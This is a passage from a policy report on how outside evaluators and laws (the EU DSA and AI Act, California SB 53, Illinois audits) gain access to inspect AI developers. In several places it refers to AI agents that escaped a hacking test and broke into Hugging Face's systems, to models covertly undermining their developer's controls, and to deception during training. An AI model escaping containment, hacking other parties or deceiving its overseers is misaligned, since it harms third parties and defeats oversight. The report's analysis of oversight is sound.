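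| OpenAI | Apollo Research, with six staff for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Reviewer, in two reports | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |
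| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a review of monitoring is also planned | Reviewer | Confidential information |
| OpenAI | Transluce, for six weeks | Whether OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception are good enough | Reviewer, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models | Non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |

METR has the broadest access of anyone in the table, with access at Anthropic close to that of the company's own risk teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR's six staff there have company hardware and office space. Infobae quotes Anthropic as saying that its employees can share information with METR's staff as they would with a colleague in the same field, except for customer data and the other categories the company withholds.

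METR's November assessment of research speed ran under separate terms that let Anthropic redact far more, so the heavy redactions in that report are weak evidence of how the third level will work. Reuters reports that Anthropic's other partnerships, including the one with Accenture's Faculty, are at an early stage and have more limited access and publication rights.

METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can test versions of the model saved at different points, read records of what the model did and see what the monitoring flagged. METR can choose what to look for within this one run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this access is less than METR had proposed in October. METR had said outside experts should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable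 to that of an employee studying the same questions.

METR can still find things that OpenAI has missed, even though it is limited to one run, but a clean result will apply only to that run. If a model learns to deceive its developer in a smaller run, METR could do everything right and have no chance of seeing it.

Apollo will have six people working full-time for four months, or about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigators. They will first examine whether training rewards a model for undermining its developer's controls. They will then look at whether strong tests provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

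Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may also withhold information for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal. Under the confidentiality clause OpenAI published in 2025, an assessor would have needed permission to describe its own terms.

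Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of any of the four agreements. Transluce staff start in early December and will test a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI pays for computing power but not for the work, and it must approve each person taking part.

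If Transluce finds a fault that exists only in an internal model, it cannot tell the public, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions to this committee. So a serious fault would at least reach people who may be able to act on it, even if OpenAI's managers preferred to keep it quiet.

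The committee is a useful safeguard only if it acts. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it did, because they won't know about the fault. The Hugging Face attack also showed that models can harm other companies before release, so internal models are a poor choice for an exception.

### What employees may tell a reviewer

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If someone else approaches, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, Boise State Public Radio reports.

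Suppose an approved employee tells Apollo that a team ignored an alarm in August. Apollo has to confirm this before publishing it. It can look for the alarm in the records only if August is one of the periods it may examine. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so, but readers would learn only that something was missing, not that it involved an alarm.

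That is better than complete silence, but the rule gives the company under review a say over whether testimony against it becomes public. To raise the matter, an employee who is not on the list would also have to involve OpenAI from the start, only weeks after the company dismissed two researchers who linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks only two of the four assessors can really talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. A reviewer who reads only formal documents may miss a decision that staff made in a chat and never wrote up. Von Arx also values interviews because employees can tell reviewers what the reviewers have overlooked.

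Several critics conclude that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, calls it an overpromise that the company is now quietly abandoning, but he is in a dispute with OpenAI. Mother Jones is also critical, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and its criticism is more persuasive because it has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Mowshowitz agrees that the agreements fall short of the promise, but he is glad OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to.

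OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, says assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

There is a reasonable case for starting with narrow questions, because a team with six weeks and a clear question may learn more than one that can look anywhere but doesn't know where to begin. Readers can also see more easily what the team did and didn't examine. The weakness is that OpenAI has to agree to each question. In the Hugging Face investigation, the one-week limit excluded most of the period when the agents were already breaking into systems.

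It is too early to credit OpenAI's agreements with any improvement in its models. Transluce had not started work when it announced its pilot, and the scope of METR's second assessment was still under discussion. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and it has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It also plans a broader assessment in early 2027. If a second reviewer published the same kind of record, readers could compare the two to see whether OpenAI declines certain requests from every reviewer or only from some.

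## What does the law require?

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed all the agreements with reviewers that this report has described so far, but a law can give someone the right to inspect a system even if its developer objects. By late November 2026, the European Union had such a law for general-purpose AI models. American laws mostly required developers to publish documents and report serious accidents, though Illinois had passed one requiring outside audits.

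### Tiers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to services that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about 10% of the population. Most of these services are social networks, shops and search engines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT to them in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). It classified ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for large AI services, according to the conference notes *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Services have four months to comply once they are added, so ChatGPT's main duties begin around the end of the year.

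The Act is probably the best working example of disclosure tiers set by law. The table draws on a summary by the Council of the EU and on the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022).

| Tier | What it may see | Who gets the result | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Reports on content moderation, risks and audits; an archive of advertisements | Everyone | Complaints and bad publicity |
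| Researchers | Public data in bulk; non-public data if a national regulator approves | Anyone who reads the research | The Commission can use the findings as evidence |
| Independent auditors, once a year | Relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | The company and regulators in full; the public without confidential passages | The company must adopt the recommendations or explain within a month why not |
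| The Commission | Documents, premises, and explanations of algorithms | The Commission, which publishes a version of its decision | Orders, and fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The company chooses and pays its auditor, but the Act limits the relationship. Cen and Alur's *Access and Evidence in AI Auditing* says that an auditor may not serve the same company for more than ten years in a row, or sell it other services in the year before or after an audit. The fee may not depend on the result. The ban on other services covers only those related to the matters under audit, so it is hard to say whether a similar rule for AI would exclude Accenture, which has a joint business with Anthropic.

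The ten-year limit weakens but does not remove the incentive to be gentle. In the earlier renewal example, a critical report cost the firm $3 million in expected fees. With a ten-year limit, a firm in its first year would still lose about $1.8 million.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the auditor to reach a high but not absolute level of assurance that the company meets its obligations.

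### Researchers and X

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can get data from platforms. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts, in a form a computer can search. For non-public data, they apply to a national regulator, which decides whether to accept them as vetted researchers and sends the request to the platform. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. The platform therefore doesn't choose who studies it, whereas OpenAI approves individual members of its assessors' teams.

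In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, partly over access to public data. It fined X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, €120 million. X had approved just under 5% of researchers' requests, the German news site Netzpolitik reports in *Digital Services Act*. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, write that X offered researchers only the same access that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

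The decision makes the researchers' right more precise, which matters because a company can formally respect a vague right and still refuse almost everyone. The Commission considers a wait of more than two months an undue delay. A platform may not demand proof that the data could serve no purpose other than studying systemic risks. It also may not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from collecting public data automatically.

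In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to make access free and process applications faster. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that the changes will last. He cites a tracker of applications to X in which no researcher had received direct access, and notes that the published description of the remedies omits how X will vet applicants. Two years had passed since the Commission first set out its objections to X, and an AI developer might replace its main model several times in that period.

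Less is known about access to non-public data, because that route did not fully open until October 2025. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal, technical and organisational barriers that still hinder research.

The X case suggests that tiers can support one another. Alaphilippe (2026) writes in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission relied on X's internal documents and on several sets of evidence from civil society groups. These groups saw less than the Commission and, unlike it, could not impose a fine, but their evidence helped it prove its case.

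But a regulator with strong powers may also withhold information from the public. The Commission did not publish its decision when it announced the fine. A committee of the US House of Representatives released a copy in January 2026. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, reports that the Commission generally presumes the evidence it collects should stay confidential. When Alaphilippe's organisation asked for the decision, the Commission replied that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. This argument resembles METR's worry about deterring developers from inviting reviewers, but it is weaker coming from the Commission, which can fine a company that doesn't answer.

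Companies can also delay disclosure by going to court. Peers reports that Amazon and Zalando challenged their place on the list of very large platforms, lost in the EU's General Court, and appealed. A judge let Amazon delay publishing information about its advertisers while its case was pending, until a higher court reversed that decision.

### What the Commission can demand from AI developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI more directly. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

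Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents that a developer must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate *systemic risks*, which are serious risks that the most capable models could pose to the whole EU. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

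If the Commission finds a serious problem, Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could therefore pay up to $1.5 billion for refusing to give an evaluator access.

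These powers would give an evaluator much of what reviewers now have to negotiate for. But the Act doesn't require the AI Office to evaluate any fixed share of models. In the inspection game's terms, the office has not committed to an inspection rate, so developers have to guess how often it will use its powers. If the office has few specialists, developers may guess a low rate.

The results go to the Commission, and the public may learn little from them. Article 78 requires officials and experts to protect trade secrets, including source code. The rules apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, so they may not cover a prototype for internal use. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

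### External evaluation under the code of practice

The AI Act does not require every developer of a general-purpose model to hire an outside auditor. *AI Audits*, a legal memo from about September 2025, explains that the Act's explicit requirement for outside audits is in its separate rules on high-risk uses. For general-purpose models, external evaluation appears in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security.

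Under the code, a developer of a model with systemic risk sends the AI Office a report on the model. The report must include any available results from independent evaluators and independent security reviews, or explain why there are none. Evaluators should be qualified and have enough access and resources, and the developer should not interfere with their tests.

A signatory may skip external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already met the code's requirements, or if it searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot because evaluators are so few.

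Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet the legal duties behind it either way. A developer that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it has assessed and reduced the risks. *AI Audits* notes that signing is a recognised way to show compliance, though not conclusive proof of it. A signatory that breaks the code may therefore have to convince the Commission that it still met its legal duties.

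### SB 53 and the attack it missed

California has relied mainly on disclosure. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish a report before releasing a model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026), the law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

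*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and publish evidence about them because companies have most of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. The report accepts that California needs a stronger system of outside assessment. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September 2025, according to *AI Audits*. The law gives no outside reviewer a routine right to examine a model.

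The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year. In the earlier examples, a developer gained $10 million by cutting a corner, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state detected every violation.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack below the reporting threshold. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

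| Kind of incident | Why the attack appears to fall outside it |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, which leads to death or bodily injury | No one was physically hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but no one was physically hurt |
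| A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents were taking part in a test, and the effect on catastrophic risk is debatable |

The last category comes closest. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills, so it was arguably not designed to provoke deception. Goyal and colleagues read the definition as covering only behaviour outside an evaluation. An exception for tests makes sense, because developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a closed environment without filing a report each time. It makes much less sense once the agents have left that environment and broken into another company's computers.

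The bigger problem is that three of the four definitions depend on harm that has already happened. This may be reasonable for deciding whom to punish, but for correcting faults, accidents that hurt nobody are the most useful to learn about, because there is still time to prevent worse ones.

OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's request for mandatory monitoring of models during training or evaluation, to catch behavior that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

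### California's suit against OpenAI

California could still investigate despite the gap in SB 53. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes this as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. A subpoena is a legal demand for information, and a court can punish a company that defies it.

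On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both claims rest on laws that are much older and more general than SB 53. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses.

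The complaint also says OpenAI had barely answered the subpoenas. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites CyberScoop, the complaint describes the reply as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, and will keep sharing information with the attorney general. No court has tested either account.

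If the state is right, about six weeks after it demanded answers it still knew less about the attack than METR and Redwood had learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. The right to compel an answer matters mainly when cooperation fails, and using it against a company with good lawyers can take a long time.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. If a court counted each of those as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, though the state could argue for a much higher count. The other remedies could matter far more. Bonta wants a court order requiring monitoring and secure test environments, and wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he challenges, according to the Associated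 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

One claim in the case is that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If that claim succeeds, a voluntary promise could have legal consequences even when no AI law requires the promised safeguard. Companies might then keep their promises more carefully, or make fewer of them.

CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the whole industry and that attorneys general from 15 states have requested information from OpenAI. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such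 an order would make inspection compulsory without a new statute.

### Mandatory audits and voluntary promises

Illinois has gone further than California on audits. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's SB 315 as the first American law to require third-party safety auditors. The audits are annual and begin in 2028.

How much mandatory audits achieve will depend on details such as who chooses the auditor. Suppose a law guarantees an inspection, but the developer picks a lenient auditor who would report a given fault only 20% of the time. An invited reviewer who comes only half the time but detects 60% of faults would be more likely to catch it, with a 30% chance.

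An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, shows what stronger terms might look like. *AI Audits* explains that it would have given auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary to check whether a developer followed its own safety protocol. The developer would have had to publish the full report within 90 days and justify any redactions, and the attorney general could have read the unredacted version. But because the auditor would mainly have checked the developer against its own protocol, a developer with a vague or undemanding one could have passed, though the bill did call for auditors to point out unclear passages.

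New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage safety and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. As with SB 53, an audit requirement was removed from the bill in the legislature. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office that will oversee developers is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

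In September 2026 Newsom signed two more California bills. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, which can help customers check an auditor's background but doesn't give the auditor access to anything. SB 813 grew out of a proposal for the state to recognise private organisations that verify AI systems.

There is no general federal requirement for such audits. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and Goyal and colleagues describe federal audit requirements for leading AI companies only as proposals.

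The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not a law either, but a self-described "statement of principles". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it with President Trump, and that Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. The accord commits the companies to strong internal controls and independent assessment, but it gives regulators no power to inspect signatories or fine them for ignoring it. It may still have some influence, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its agreements with four assessors in November.

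### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They need only publish a summary of the audit, which can leave outsiders with very little to read. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Cen and Alur give the penalty as up to $1,500 per instance.

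In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Briana Vecchione and colleagues examined how employers had responded. Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The researchers could not tell whether this reflects widespread noncompliance. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that a manager's judgement still matters enough to exempt the tool. The compliance rate would be 100% if the 18 employers with published audits were the only ones of the 391 using a covered tool, but only about 9% if half of the 391 used one.

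Outsiders face the same difficulty in Dye's model, but here the law creates it by not requiring exempt employers to say they are exempt.

The city's enforcement did little to clarify this. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, since rejected applicants usually have no way of knowing that software influenced the decision.

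An AI audit law could avoid much of this by requiring every developer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it is exempt. A missing document would then be a violation, and a false statement would be evidence against whoever signed it. There are few enough large AI developers for a regulator to check each statement. New York's RAISE Act takes a step in this direction by requiring large developers to register with the state.

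### Who can withdraw a right, and who can compel an answer?

A contract can give a reviewer deeper access than most regulators have ever used. METR's six staff at Anthropic can talk to employees almost as colleagues, and they didn't have to wait for new legislation. But the right to access lasts only as long as the contract, and users who depend on the system usually cannot enforce it.

| Inspection right | Who can withdraw it | Who can compel an answer | What refusal can cost the company |
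|---|---|---|---|
| METR's access at Anthropic | Anthropic, at least when the agreement ends | A court at most, if refusal breaks the contract | Bad publicity, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Vetted researcher's access under the DSA | The regulator, if the researcher no longer qualifies | The Commission | Up to 6% of annual turnover |
| Commission's power to evaluate models | EU legislators | The Commission | Up to 3% of annual turnover or €15 million |
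| California's subpoena | The attorney general or a court | A court | Penalties for contempt of court |
| Independent assessment under the White House accord | Each company | No one | Bad publicity |

Politicians can withdraw a statutory right even though developers cannot. CBS News reports that Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation. A future Congress could override both SB 53 and the Illinois audit requirement at once. A contract between METR and Anthropic would probably survive such a change, so reviewers have some reason to want both statutory and contractual rights.

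Regulators and outside evaluators such as METR also make up for each other's weaknesses. A regulator may have the power to demand every log from a training run but no one who can interpret them, while METR may have the right people but no power to demand access. The AI Act addresses this by letting the Commission appoint independent experts, who then work with its authority. A developer that refused these experts access would risk a fine, whereas one that refuses METR under a private agreement risks only a contract dispute.

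A government can also obtain rights by agreement. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the plan after the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the agreement, citing POLITICO. Because OpenAI needed the state's approval, Bonta had far more bargaining power than an evaluator who needs the company's invitation. He could have asked for outside inspectors as well as an internal committee. Governments will have similar opportunities whenever a developer needs a permit, a large public contract or approval for a merger.
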